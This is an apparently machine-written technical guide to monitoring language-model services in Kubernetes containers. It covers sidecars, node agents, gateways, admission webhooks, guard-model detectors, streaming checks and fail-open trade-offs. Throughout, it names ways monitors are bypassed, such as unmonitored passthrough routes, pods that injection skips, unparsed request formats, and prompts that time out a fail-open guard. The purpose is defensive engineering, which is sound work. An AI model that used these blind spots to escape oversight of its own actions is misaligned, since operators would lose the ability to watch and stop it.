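# Monitoring AI Services That Run in Software Containers

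## What is an AI service in a container, and what is there to monitor?

An AI service is a program that holds a trained model and answers requests over a network. For example, a chat application sends the service a question as text and receives text back. Many organisations run these programs in software containers. A container is one or more processes that run from a packaged set of files and have their own view of files, network and process list, but share the host machine's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware, and other programs must go through it to open a file or use the network. A monitor is a component that observes the running service and records activity, raises alerts or blocks actions. What it can observe depends a good deal on whether it runs inside or outside the container.

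### What a container separates, and what it shares

Linux containers rely mainly on two kernel features. The first, namespaces, gives a process its own version of a resource that the whole machine would otherwise share. The Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for mount points (which files appear where), network devices and ports, process IDs, user IDs and the hostname. A process list taken inside a container may show four entries on a machine that runs several hundred processes.

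Control groups, or cgroups, limit the resources a process can use. Chandramouli (2017) writes in *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* that their purpose is to keep one process from taking all the resources and starving the others. The kernel slows a container that reaches its processor limit by restricting its processor time, and kills a container that exceeds its memory limit.

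All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, a bulletin from the US standards institute, that a container's package should include only the application's own executables and libraries, and that the host's kernel supplies the remaining operating-system functions. When a program in a container opens a file, starts another process or connects to a network address, it makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call. An observer at the kernel can therefore follow all the containers at once. The separation between containers also has gaps. Chandramouli noted in 2017 that some resources, such as devices, had no namespace. The current list of eight namespace types still has none for devices, which include the graphics processors (GPUs) that most large models run on.

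A container starts from a package called an image. Operators normally replace a container rather than change it while it is running. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, they build a new image, destroy the old container and start a new one, and they keep any data that must survive in storage outside the container. A log that a monitor writes only to the container's own file system is therefore lost at the next update.

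### Pods, nodes and microservices

People who run more than a few containers use an orchestrator to place and restart them. The best known is Kubernetes, which is open source. Each physical or virtual machine on which it runs containers is called a node. Its smallest unit is the pod, which *Pods*, a page in the Kubernetes documentation, defines as one or more containers with shared storage and network resources. A pod's containers always run on the same node, share one network address and can reach each other as if they were programs on a single computer. Most pods hold one container, but some also hold a helper container called a sidecar, which is one of several places to run a monitor.

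Pods are disposable. If a pod's node fails, Kubernetes creates a replacement pod on a healthy node. The replacement normally has a new network address, so a monitor that indexes its records only by address will lose track of the service.

Orchestrators suit applications that developers have split into microservices, small services that each do one job and call one another over the network. In *Microservice Architecture Patterns for Scalable Machine Learning Systems*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) review how companies such as Netflix, Uber and Google divide machine-learning systems into separate services for preparing data, training models and serving them. One benefit they list is fault isolation, which means that when one service fails, the others keep running. They also concede that having many services makes it hard to find which one caused a problem. Fault isolation is of limited help for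 AI because it concerns services that stop working. An AI service can return a wrong answer while it is still running, and the next service in the chain will process that answer as ordinary input.

Karanam and Bhargav propose turning a finished model into a service that other programs call through REST or gRPC, two common conventions for requests between programs. For a language model, an inference server provides this service. It loads the model, groups incoming requests into batches so that the GPU can process them together, and returns the answers. vLLM is a widely used open-source example.

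### One request, followed through the service

For example, a pod might have one container, in which an inference server holds a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training). At two bytes each, the parameters fill 16 gigabytes of GPU memory. The model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which means that each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers. Ten requests arrive every second, each with a prompt of 200 tokens, and each receives an answer of 500 tokens. That comes to 864,000 requests and about 605 million tokens a day.

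The request arrives as a network message. A monitor could read the text, its length, the time and any information that identifies the sender. The text often contains more than what the user typed. In a chat, it usually includes the earlier turns of the conversation and the operator's standing instructions.

Next the server converts the text to tokens and adds the request to a batch. If it produces 50 tokens a second for each user, an answer takes about ten seconds, and with ten new requests a second, about 100 are in progress at any moment. A monitor can observe resource use at this stage, but it cannot easily trace a jump in GPU memory to one user because the measurement covers the whole batch.

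For every token, each of the model's 32 layers then computes a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. That is 131,072 numbers per token, or 262 kilobytes at two bytes each. A request of 700 tokens produces about 184 megabytes of activations, while its text, at roughly four characters a token, takes up less than 3 kilobytes. These figures count one list per layer and exclude the intermediate values each layer also computes. The server ordinarily discards the activations within moments, so a monitor has to capture them while the computation runs.

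The model's last layer gives the server a score for every token in the vocabulary. The server picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation, 500 times in total. A monitor could read the text as it grows and the scores, which show how highly the model scored each chosen token relative to the alternatives. Many servers send each token to the user as soon as it is picked, so a monitor meant to stop harmful text may not detect any until part of the answer has already been sent.

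Some operators also give the model tools for tasks such as searching, running code or sending messages. The model's answer can then include a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments. Software around the model carries out the call. If that software runs in the same container as the model, its work is visible there as system calls. If it runs elsewhere, only the text of the call and a network connection are visible in the model's container.

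The server makes system calls throughout its operation. When it starts, it uses them to open the model's files and a network port. Afterwards, it mostly uses them to receive and send data and to pass work to the GPU. A new command shell, or a connection to an address that the service has never used, would be unusual.

### Three groups of signals

All these observations fall into three groups:

- *Inputs and outputs*: the request text, the answer text and tool calls as the model wrote them.
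- *Internal activity*: the activations, and the scores from which the server picks each token.
- *Actions on the system*: system calls, with the files, processes and connections that they involve, and the use of processor, memory and network.

A problem that is obvious in one group can be invisible in another. Suppose an attacker has tampered with a library in the inference server so that it copies every prompt to an outside address. The model's answers and activations stay the same, but the connection to the outside address is evidence of the attack. If the model gives bad medical advice, the fault is in the text, and the server makes the same system calls as it would for good advice. A tool call belongs to two groups because the model writes it and software then executes it. A monitor with access to both the text and the execution can compare them, and a call that reads as a weather search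 but deletes a directory deserves attention.

### Recording, alerting and blocking

*Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by Google's reliability engineers, defines monitoring as collecting, processing, aggregating and displaying real-time quantitative data about a system, and an alert as a notification for a human to read. Monitors of AI services can often also stop a request, which neither definition includes. Collecting data, alerting people and stopping requests have quite different requirements.

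Some monitors record evidence for later use. Google's *Monitoring*, a companion chapter, names several forms, including metrics (numbers over time), logs (entries for single events) and traces (which follow a request from one service to the next). In the running example, a full day's text takes up about 2.4 gigabytes, so one disk can hold years of it, while that day's activations would take up nearly 160 terabytes. An operator can keep all of the text if privacy rules allow it, but will have to reduce the activations greatly as the service produces them.

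An alert takes up human attention, which is scarcer than disk space. The Google engineers write that they can respond urgently to a page only a few times a day before they tire, and they want every page to call for action.

A monitor can block a request or answer only if it is inline, meaning that the traffic must pass through it before going on. An out-of-band monitor receives a copy and checks it separately. Suppose a check takes 0.2 seconds. If it runs inline before the model, it adds that delay to every request, and because ten requests arrive each second, it must handle two at a time on average. If it falls behind, users wait longer. If the same check runs out-of-band, it adds almost no delay. It could take a minute, or examine only one request in fifty. But the user may already have the answer when the check finishes, and the operator can then act only on later requests, for instance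 by suspending the account.

### Why health checks miss these failures

Orchestrators already check on their containers. In Kubernetes, an agent on each node periodically runs a command in the container, opens a network connection to it or sends it a web request. (Kubernetes calls these checks "probes", but in neural network research a probe is a small classifier that reads activations.) If a check fails, Kubernetes can restart the container. Beyond such checks, Google recommends four basic measurements for any service with users: latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how full the service is).

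Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a medicine, and the model answers with ten times the correct amount. The server returns this answer in the usual ten seconds, with HTTP status code 200, which signals success. Traffic and saturation are normal, and an error count based on status codes does not rise. A restart would not help, because the new container loads the same 8 billion parameters.

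Google's reliability engineers knew this problem from ordinary web services. They count a success code with the wrong content as an error, and they warn that only end-to-end tests can detect it. Such a test, which they call black-box monitoring, sends a request as a user would and inspects the result. (Their white-box monitoring uses logs and counters that a program exposes, and does not involve reading a model's activations.) The tester of a web page knows what the right content is, but a language model receives open-ended prompts, most of which have no stored correct answer. An operator can, and probably should, send the model fifty questions with known answers every hour, but the results measure its performance on those questions and are only indirect evidence about the 36,000 requests that users sent in the same hour.

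### What practitioners monitor in machine-learning systems

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent survey of existing practice, but it covers an older kind of machine-learning system. It is a multivocal literature review, which is a systematic review that includes "grey" sources, such as company websites and tool documentation, as well as academic papers. The team's search of six databases returned 9,147 results, and they found another 109 sources by following references and citations. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 136 sources, of which 100 were formal publications and 36 were grey.

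Across the formal and grey literature, the most common monitoring targets were model performance, data drift and anomalies. Data drift, a shift in a model's inputs away from its training data, was more prominent in the grey literature (26%) than in the formal literature (18%). Operational measures such as response time and throughput were also more prominent in grey sources. Fairness and safety appeared fairly often. Only formal publications covered privacy, trust or sustainability, and only one paper monitored business value.

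Most drift detection compares two distributions. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) is the share of earlier values at or below x, and F₂(x) is the share of recent ones. In the running example, an operator could compute D for prompt length. If 60% of last month's prompts had at most 200 tokens but only 35% of this week's do, D is at least 0.25. The operator then knows that the traffic has changed, but not whether any answer was harmful.

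Performance is harder to measure, because measuring accuracy requires correct answers for comparison, and these often arrive late or never. Nearly half of the 136 sources did without correct answers. Naveed and colleagues describe several substitutes, including the model's confidence in its answers. Another is to train a second model for the same task and treat disagreement between the two as a sign of a possible error.

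The review is limited as evidence about a service like the one above. Naveed and colleagues excluded all work on large language models and other foundation models, so their sources mostly concern classifiers and similar systems with a narrow range of outputs. They also counted publications rather than what organisations run. About a dozen of the 36 grey sources were preprints, and others were tool documentation, which shows what a product offers more than what its customers use.

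Of the three groups of signals, the studies mostly monitored inputs and outputs. Few looked at internal activity; some used the scores behind a prediction, and one compared the paths of activity through a network's neurons. On the system side, Naveed and colleagues found that tools made for machine learning often leave out infrastructure, and that general resource monitors such as Prometheus cover it instead. The infrastructure metrics in their tables are quantities, such as processor and memory use, disk operations and network traffic. None of them records which file a service opened or which program it started.

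## Where can a monitor be attached?

An operator can attach a monitor to an AI service in five places: in a library inside the service's process, in a sidecar in the same pod, in an agent on the node, at a gateway or proxy on the network path, or in a separate service that receives copies of the traffic. The place largely determines which of the three groups of signals the monitor can reach. It also determines which team has to make changes to install the monitor, and that is often not the team that wants it.

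### A library inside the service's process

An operator can load monitoring code into the inference server, which is an ordinary program usually written largely in Python. The code may be a wrapper around the function that handles requests, or a hook, which is a function that runs each time a chosen layer of the model finishes computing. To install it, the team that runs the model changes the server's code or start-up settings and releases a new container image.

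Monitoring code inside the server process can read each request after decryption, the answer as it is generated, the scores for each token, and the activations before the server discards them. A monitor anywhere else gets activations only if code in the process exports them. In-process code is less able to track actions on the system. It can record the files that the server's Python code opens, but it can miss system calls that compiled components make directly, and it cannot observe a second process in the container.

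The library also stops when the server stops. If a bug in the monitor crashes the process, users lose the roughly 100 answers in progress, and the replacement process has to load 16 gigabytes of parameters before it can answer. Even a one-line correction to the monitor usually requires a new release of the server.

### A sidecar in the same pod

A sidecar avoids some of these problems because it is a separate container. The idea appeared in Kubernetes' *The distributed system toolkit patterns* (2015), and *Design patterns for container-based distributed systems* (Burns and Oppenheimer, 2016) set it out more fully, describing three ways to combine containers on one machine. In the paper's main example of a sidecar, a web server writes logs to local disk, and a second container streams them to storage elsewhere in the cluster. An "ambassador" relays the main container's network traffic, and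 an "adapter" converts its output to a standard form, for instance so one monitoring tool can read the metrics of many programs. Engineers now tend to call all three sidecars, and a monitor can take any of these forms.

Burns and Oppenheimer concede that a developer can always build the extra function into the main container, which for a monitor means the library described above. They give five reasons for keeping it separate:

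- The kernel can limit its resources separately. Their log saver uses spare processor time when the web server is not busy.
- A different team can build and test it.
- The same image can accompany many different services.
- If it fails, the main container can carry on.
- Operators can upgrade it, or return to an old version, without touching the main container.

They warn that the last point means someone has to test the combinations of versions. With five versions of the server and four of the monitor in use, there are twenty pairs to test. The fourth reason also has a drawback for a monitor. A web server loses some logs if it keeps running without its log saver, but a language model that keeps running without its monitor answers users unwatched.

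A sidecar can read requests and answers if the operator routes them through it or if the server writes them to a file that both containers can open. It can read activations only if the server exports them. It does not receive the server's system calls, and it normally has its own process list, although a pod setting can merge the lists of all the containers. Adding a sidecar requires changing the pod definition but not the server's image. The model team can make that change by hand, or a platform team can make it for all teams.

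### The sidecar's life cycle in Kubernetes

Kubernetes has long had init containers, which normally run to completion one at a time before the main containers start. Kubernetes' *Sidecar Containers* explains that an init container becomes a sidecar when its definition includes `restartPolicy: Always`. Kubernetes then waits only for it to start before moving on, keeps it running beside the main container, restarts it if it exits, and stops it after the main container stops. If an operator changes the sidecar's image, Kubernetes restarts that container and leaves the rest of the pod running.

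A shortened definition for the running example could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: llm-8b
spec:
  initContainers:
    - name: monitor
      image: monitor:1.4
      restartPolicy: Always      # makes this init container a sidecar
      ports:
        - containerPort: 9000    # users' requests arrive here
      startupProbe:              # model-server waits for this check
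        httpGet:
          path: /started         # is the monitor working?
          port: 9000
        periodSeconds: 2
        failureThreshold: 30     # allow about 60 seconds
      readinessProbe:            # no new traffic while this fails
        httpGet:
          path: /ready           # are monitor and model both working?
          port: 9000
        periodSeconds: 5
        failureThreshold: 3
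  containers:
    - name: model-server
      image: model-server:2.0    # holds the 8-billion-parameter model
      args: ["--host", "127.0.0.1", "--port", "8000"]
      resources:
        limits:
          nvidia.com/gpu: 1
```

The monitor receives each request on port 9000 and passes it to the model server at 127.0.0.1:8000. That address is reachable only from inside the pod, so clients outside the pod cannot bypass the monitor.

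#### Before native support

Until 2023, Kubernetes had no setting for sidecars. According to Kubernetes, people had two workarounds. They could run the monitor as an init container, which had a fixed place in the start order but had to exit before the main container could start. Or they could run it as a second main container, which ran for as long as the pod but had no guaranteed place in the start order.

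Kubernetes' *KEP-753*, the design document for native sidecars, describes the problems they were meant to fix. If the main program crashed before a logging container had started, the logs that would have explained the crash could be lost. The last records could also be lost if the logging container stopped first at shutdown. A monitor could also keep a job from ending. A job is a task that runs to completion, such as a nightly test that sends a model fifty questions and stores the answers. When the test finished, the monitor beside it was still running, so Kubernetes did not count the pod as finished. Some companies ran their own modified versions of Kubernetes to get around this.

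Developers first proposed a remedy in May 2018. Kubernetes added native sidecars as an alpha (experimental) feature in version 1.28, in August 2023, and turned them on by default in version 1.29. They became stable in version 1.33, released on 23 April 2025 (Kubernetes, 2025).

#### Why "started" does not mean "ready"

Kubernetes starts the main container once the sidecar has started. Without a startup check, it treats the sidecar as started as soon as its process is running. At that point, a monitor in the sidecar may still be loading its rules or a guard model of several gigabytes.

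Kubernetes' *Start Sidecar First* tests which checks make the main program wait for a sidecar. When the sidecar had a readiness check that always failed, the main program still started at almost the same moment as the sidecar. A liveness check that always failed made Kubernetes restart the sidecar repeatedly, while the main program kept running. When a startup check took 15 seconds, the main program waited for it. A script attached to the sidecar's start (a `postStart` hook) can also make the main program wait, but the operator has to write the waiting loop.

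The startup check therefore closes the gap at launch, but it must not depend on the model server. If `/started` also tested whether the model had loaded, Kubernetes would wait for the monitor while the monitor waited for a server that Kubernetes had not yet started, and the pod would never leave its initial stage. The definition above has two separate addresses for its checks to avoid this mistake, which Kubernetes developers foresaw.

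The readiness check covers the period after launch. A sidecar's readiness counts towards the readiness of the whole pod, and Kubernetes' normal load balancing sends new connections only to ready pods. If the monitor hangs, three checks five seconds apart have to fail before Kubernetes marks the pod as not ready. At ten requests a second, up to about 150 requests could arrive in that time. With the definition above, they would get stuck because they have to pass through the monitor. If the monitor only read log files, the model would still answer them.

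Neither check stops a model server that is already running. Kubernetes developers say that native sidecars are not a security control for ensuring that other containers run only while the sidecar is healthy, and that restarts are a "best effort". An operator who wants the model to serve requests only while the monitor is working has to enforce that in the request path.

#### Shutdown

When Kubernetes stops a pod, all its containers share a grace period, which is 30 seconds by default. In the running example, the server needs about ten seconds to finish its answers, which leaves the monitor about twenty to send its last records. If the server hangs and uses up the whole period, the monitor gets a stop signal and has about two seconds to send them.

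Kubernetes does not restart a monitor that crashes during shutdown. The original design included such restarts, but the developers postponed them because they required deep changes to how pods end. In *KEP-4438*, they propose an alpha version for release 1.38, switched off by default, though some design questions are still open. Until then, up to 100 answers could finish without a monitor each time one crashes during shutdown.

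### Adding the sidecar automatically

One team can easily add a monitor to one pod definition. If many teams maintain 300 definitions, some will forget to add it, so operators often have the cluster insert the monitoring sidecar automatically. Service meshes made this method common (see the section on gateways below).

Every request to create a pod normally goes to the Kubernetes API server, the cluster's central point of control. Before storing the pod's definition, the server can send it to an admission webhook, a small web service that the operator has registered. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes mutating webhooks, which run first and can return a list of edits, and validating webhooks, which run after all the edits and can only accept or reject the result. Injection uses a mutating webhook. The model team submits a definition with only the `model-server` container, and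 the webhook adds the `monitor` container. For requests to the model to pass through the monitor, the webhook must also change the model server's port or redirect the pod's traffic.

#### Pods that injection misses

Istio's *Sidecar Injection Problems*, a troubleshooting guide for a widely used service mesh, shows how a pod can end up without its sidecar. A namespace, in this context, is a named division of a cluster, unlike the Linux kernel feature of the same name. Istio's webhook skips:

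- pods in the system namespaces `kube-system` and `kube-public`;
- pods that use the node's own network address, because Istio's rules for redirecting traffic only work inside a pod's separate network;
- pods in a namespace without the right label, if the operator has made injection opt-in;
- pods with a label that switches injection off, which whoever writes the pod definition can add.

Pods that were already running when the operator installed the webhook also stay unchanged until something replaces them. Static pods stay unchanged too, because a node starts them from a local file without first sending a request to the API server.

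Injection can also fail. A setting called the failure policy determines what happens when the API server cannot reach the webhook. With `Fail`, the server refuses to create the pod. With `Ignore`, it creates the pod without the webhook's edits or checks. KEDA, a tool that scales services, registers its own validating webhooks with `Ignore` by default, according to its *Admission Webhooks* documentation. Users have to choose `Fail` if they want a guaranteed check. Istio normally blocks the pod if injection fails, but its guide also reproduces a case in which a network setting cut off the webhook and the API server created the pod anyway. The only related error message was in the API server's log, where a model team would be unlikely to look.

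With `Fail`, Kubernetes cannot create any pod that the webhook covers while the webhook is down, including replacements for pods on a failed node. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* therefore recommends running several copies of the webhook behind a load balancer and setting short timeouts.

Older tools that edit pod definitions can cause a different fault, because some delete fields they do not recognise. Kubernetes' *Adopting Sidecar Containers* warns that such a tool can remove `restartPolicy: Always`. Kubernetes then treats the monitor as an ordinary init container and waits for it to finish before starting the model server. The monitor never finishes, so the model server never starts, which at least prevents the service from running unmonitored.

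#### A policy that refuses unmonitored pods

A validating webhook can catch many of the pods that injection missed. It receives the pod's final definition, after any other webhooks have edited it, and rejects the pod if the monitor is absent. Operators can write this rule themselves or use a policy tool such as Kyverno. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* lists similar uses, such as rejecting images without a proper version tag or requiring resource limits.

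In the running example, the rule could refuse any pod that requests a GPU unless the pod has an init container with an approved monitor image, `restartPolicy: Always` and a startup check. A GPU request is a better criterion than a label such as `type: ai-model`, because a team can forget to add the label but can hardly run a large model at a useful speed without a GPU. The rule would still miss small models that run on ordinary processors. The Kubernetes documentation also warns that if a webhook selects pods by their labels, users may be able to bypass it by changing the labels.

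The rule needs to use the failure policy `Fail` and cover the namespaces that injection leaves out, with named exceptions for the cluster's own components. Even then, it checks only the definition, so a monitor with an empty list of rules would pass.

### A node agent

A node agent doesn't have to be injected into the services' pods, so their images and pod definitions stay the same. Kubernetes can use an object called a DaemonSet to run one copy of the agent on every node, including nodes that join the cluster later. If a node has eight GPUs and runs eight copies of the model service, one agent monitors all eight copies.

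The agent can observe every container's actions on the system from the shared kernel, and it uses each process's control group to identify its pod. This makes it well suited to detecting an unexpected command shell or a connection to a new address. It can usually collect the server's log output too, because the node stores that output in files. It cannot easily read prompts and answers that are encrypted in transit. It can find out how much GPU memory a process uses from the GPU's driver, but it does not get the activations held in that memory.

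The agent needs broad permissions on the machine, so a platform or security team usually runs it. The model team may not know it is there. Some cloud products run containers without giving the customer access to the nodes, so the customer cannot install an agent there.

On a new node, Kubernetes may start a model service before the agent is running, which leaves a gap in monitoring. Operators can prevent this by marking new nodes as unavailable to ordinary pods and removing the mark once the agent reports that it is working.

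### A gateway or a service mesh

A gateway is a shared entry point that receives client requests for many services and forwards each one to the right service. It can read inputs and outputs, and it can often identify the customer behind each request. If one customer sends the same suspicious prompt to twenty services, the gateway receives all twenty requests. A platform team can cover every service behind the gateway with a single update to its rules.

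A gateway has no access to the model's activations or to actions on the system, and it receives the scores behind each token only if the server returns them with the answer. It also misses requests that bypass it, such as those from another program in the cluster that connects directly to the model's pod. Operators can block these direct connections with network rules that allow the pod to accept connections only from the gateway.

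A service mesh manages direct calls between services, using proxies (programs that relay network traffic) and a central component that configures them. In the original design, each pod has its own proxy as a sidecar. The proxies encrypt traffic between services, verify which service is calling, and record metrics. Istio uses a proxy called Envoy, and rules inside the pod redirect the service's traffic through it, so the service's ports and code don't have to change. Traffic between Envoy and the service is unencrypted, and according to Istio, any other container in the pod can capture it. A monitor in a second sidecar could therefore read a copy of the prompts, but capturing that copy would not let it block them.

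Newer designs don't use a sidecar. In Istio's ambient mode, which its developers declared ready for general use in November 2024, a proxy on each node handles encryption and identity for all the pods there, and optional shared proxies, called waypoints, read the web requests. Cilium, a networking project, does much of the connection-level work in the Linux kernel with eBPF, which runs small verified programs there. To read web requests, it passes traffic to a shared proxy on the node.

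Supporters of sidecar-less meshes argue that operators can add or upgrade the mesh without editing or restarting every pod, and can run fewer proxies. The problems of start order and unfinished jobs also mostly disappear. Supporters of the sidecar, including the developers of the Linkerd mesh, value its isolation. If a pod's proxy crashes or an attacker takes it over, the damage is mostly confined to that pod, while a shared proxy carries the traffic and keys of every service on its node. They also find a proxy easier to reason about when it starts, stops and scales with its service.

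Both sides have a reasonable case. Native sidecars have weakened one argument against the older design, which was that meshes relied on workarounds to start the proxy first and stop it last. But the change also has a drawback for Istio. Kubernetes developers expected pods to start more slowly when the main container has to wait for the proxy.

For monitoring a language model, the choice of mesh matters mainly because it affects whether the monitor can read the text. Ambient mode's node proxy handles connections without interpreting the requests inside them, so an operator who wants to check prompts has to add a waypoint or put the monitor elsewhere.

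### A separate service fed with copies

The last place is an out-of-band service, outside the request's path. It collects nothing itself, so the inference server, a sidecar, a gateway or a log collector has to send it copies of requests and answers. What it can monitor depends on which component sends the data. Copies from a gateway contain only text and details of who made the request, while a library inside the process could also send a reduced form of the activations, and a node agent could send records of system calls.

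This is the easiest place to combine all three groups of signals, if the senders attach a common request number or at least an accurate time and the pod's name. In the running example, the service could then match a tool call in an answer with the process that started half a second later. It can also compare many model services.

The model service needs no change when a gateway makes the copies, but other setups may need new code in the inference server. A safety team or an outside company can operate the monitor without access to the machines that run the model, and can replace it during the day without users noticing.

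A broken stream of copies is easy to overlook, because a monitor that receives nothing raises no alarms. A simple safeguard is to compare counts. If the gateway forwarded 36,000 requests in an hour and the monitor received 31,000 copies, 5,000 requests went unexamined, and the operator should get an alert even if every copy that arrived was harmless.

### The five places compared

The table describes typical installations. "If exported" means that code in the inference server has to send the data out.

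| Place | What must change | Inputs and outputs | Internal activity | Actions on the system | Can it block a request? | Usual operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the process | Server code or settings, and the image | Yes | Yes | Partly, within its own process | Yes | Model team |
| Sidecar | Pod definition, by hand or by injection | Yes, if traffic or logs reach it | If exported | Very little | Yes, if inline | Model team or platform team |
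| Node agent | Nothing in the service | Logs; encrypted traffic only with difficulty | No | Yes, for every container on the node | Not usually by its content | Platform or security team |
| Gateway or mesh proxy | Clients' address, or the mesh's settings | Yes, for traffic that passes through it and that it can interpret | Scores only, if the server returns them | No | Yes | Platform team |
| Separate service with copies | Whatever sends the copies | Yes, if copied | If exported | If a node agent sends records | No | Safety team or outside company |

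## How does a monitor read and block what goes in and out?

Requests and answers are the easiest of the three groups of signals to read, because they are text. Blocking them is harder, because an inline monitor delays every request and its faults affect users.

### An inline check, step by step

Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* documents an inline monitor for OpenShift AI, the company's platform for running models on Kubernetes. Google sells a comparable service, Model Armor, and *Guardrails at the gateway* (Song and Wang, 2026) describes how it checks requests to models on GKE, Google's Kubernetes service. The two monitors attach at different points, but a request goes through much the same steps in both.

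#### Redirecting and decrypting the request

In Red Hat's design, client programs must be given the address of the Guardrails Orchestrator, which coordinates the checks and forwards requests to vLLM. (Unlike a container orchestrator, it does not place containers on machines.) Google's design requires no change to the clients, because their requests already arrive at a load balancer in front of the cluster. An extension there sends each request to Model Armor before it goes on to the model's pod.

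Prompts normally travel encrypted, so a monitor can read them only where an encrypted connection ends, such as at the load balancer. In Red Hat's design, the Guardrails Orchestrator reads the request and then opens new connections to the model and to each detector. The operator can encrypt these connections by supplying certificates. Every detector holds users' prompts in readable form, so it needs the same protection as the model server.

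#### Finding the text

A request is a structured message, usually in JSON, and the monitor has to identify which fields hold the text. Red Hat's preset routes accept the common chat format but not the older completions format. New formats also keep appearing. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) lists support for routing OpenAI's Responses format among the additions to KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes. If a monitor lets through messages that it cannot parse, an attacker can bypass it by finding a format that the model server can parse and the monitor cannot.

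The operator also has to decide how much of a conversation to check. If the monitor reads only the newest message, a user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. Reading the whole conversation each time lets the monitor see the full request but takes more compute. Over ten turns that each add 100 tokens, a monitor processes 1,000 tokens if it reads only the new text and 5,500 if it starts from the beginning at every turn.

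#### Running the detectors

Red Hat's detectors are separate web servers. The Guardrails Orchestrator sends each one a list of texts, with settings for the checks to run. The built-in detector looks for fixed patterns such as credit card numbers, email addresses and US social security numbers, and can check whether an answer is valid JSON. Operators can add text classifiers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of Red Hat's examples is a classifier for hateful and profane text with 38 million parameters, about 1/200 the size of the 8-billion-parameter model in the running example.

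Such a classifier is a guard model, a separate model that classifies the inputs or outputs of the model it monitors. Pattern matching is fast and predictable, but it misses a card number written out in words and may flag an order number that has the same format as a card number. A guard model can recognise a threat in wording that nobody anticipated, but its mistakes are harder to predict, and running guard models across 300 services takes a lot of computing power. The next section covers probes, an alternative that classifies the monitored model's activations. Red Hat suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold for a detector and notes that the best value varies between detectors.

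An operator can combine detectors into preset routes, each with its own web address. For the running example, a configuration could look like this:

```yaml
detectors:
  - name: personal-data
    server: built-in-detector
    input: true              # check prompts
    output: true             # check answers
    detector_params:
      regex: [credit-card, email]
  - name: hateful-text       # a separately served guard model
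    input: true
    output: true
    detector_params: {}
routes:
  - name: checked
    detectors: [personal-data, hateful-text]
  - name: passthrough
    detectors:               # none
```

When a client uses the `checked` address, both detectors check its prompt and the answer. Red Hat's example also includes the `passthrough` route, which has no detectors. This route is useful for testing, but any client that can reach it can skip the checks, so an operator should remove it or restrict access to it before opening the service to users.

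#### Passing, altering or refusing

Once the detectors return their results, the monitor can pass the text on unchanged, alter it (by replacing a card number with asterisks, for instance) or refuse the request. When Model Armor rejects a prompt, the client receives an error with status code 400, the model never processes the prompt, and Google's logging tools record which policy the prompt violated. If Model Armor approves the prompt, it also scans the model's answer before the user receives it.

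Google engineers Song and Wang argue that operators should not rely on the model's own refusals. A model usually declines a harmful request in a polite sentence with status code 200, so the security logs record a successful transaction and the security team does not learn of the attack. This is a good argument for a separate monitor, although an out-of-band monitor could also find those refusals in the logs. Song and Wang call the design high-performance but give no figures for the delay it adds or the share of attacks it detects.

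Detectors also find only what they are built to find. The answer that gives ten times the correct dose of a medicine would pass every detector in the configuration above, because it contains no card number, hateful language or malicious link.

If each check takes 0.2 seconds, checking both the prompt and the answer adds 0.4 seconds to a request that takes about ten seconds. An operator can avoid most of the delay from the prompt check by starting the model immediately and holding its output until the check finishes. If the check rejects the prompt, the model will have produced about ten unused tokens, or 2% of a normal answer. Starting the model early is unsafe if the software around it can execute a tool call before the check finishes.

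Red Hat now labels this design as legacy and directs customers to NeMo Guardrails, which also sits between the user and vLLM. The main difference is that the NeMo server can run many of the checks as Python functions in its own pod, though it can still call outside detectors.

### Streamed answers

Most chat applications display an answer while the model is still writing it. In the running example, a monitor that waits for the complete answer leaves the user looking at an empty screen for ten seconds. Red Hat currently supports only sending the whole text to a detector as a single piece, so the detector can't judge an answer until the model has finished writing it.

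A common compromise is to hold back a fixed number of tokens. The monitor collects the first 50, checks them, and releases them while the model writes the next 50. The delay before the first visible text is

delay = tokens held back ÷ tokens per second + time for one check

If the monitor holds back 50 tokens and the model produces 50 tokens a second, the wait is one second, plus 0.2 seconds for the check. The end of the answer arrives about 0.2 seconds late because the last piece is delayed only by its own check.

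Shorter pieces reduce the wait but give the detector less to judge. A list of chemicals may look harmless until a sentence 250 tokens later explains what to do with them, and by then the user has the list. If the monitor reads each piece alone, it can also miss a phrase that is split across two pieces. Rereading the answer from the start each time partly avoids both problems, but with 50-token pieces, the monitor then processes 50 + 100 + … + 500 = 2,750 tokens for a 500-token answer, unless the guard model can reuse its earlier computation. Pieces of this size also require ten checks per answer instead of one, or about 100 checks a second for a single service that receives ten requests a second.

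When a later check fails, the monitor can cut the answer short. A chat application may also remove the text from the screen, but a program that called the service directly has already received it and may have acted on it.

### When the monitor does not respond

An inline monitor sometimes crashes or takes too long, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether requests then go through unchecked (the monitor fails open) or stop (it fails closed). This choice affects every request, unlike the same choice for Kubernetes webhooks, which affects only new pods.

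A monitor that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it fails closed, the service has about 43 minutes of extra outage, assuming the monitor and the model don't fail at the same time. At ten requests a second, the service refuses roughly 26,000 requests during that outage. If the monitor fails open, users notice nothing, and the model answers the same 26,000 requests without a check.

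Monthly outage time grows with the number of parts that must all work. With three detectors in a row, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, it is about 130 minutes. Redundancy reduces it. Two independent copies of one detector would be down at the same time for less than three seconds a month, though in practice a faulty rule update tends to disable both.

Averages also apply only when faults are accidental. An attacker who discovers that very long prompts make a guard model exceed its time limit can get each such prompt past a monitor that fails open. If the monitor fails closed, it refuses those prompts, and other users are affected only if there are enough of them to slow the guard model down.

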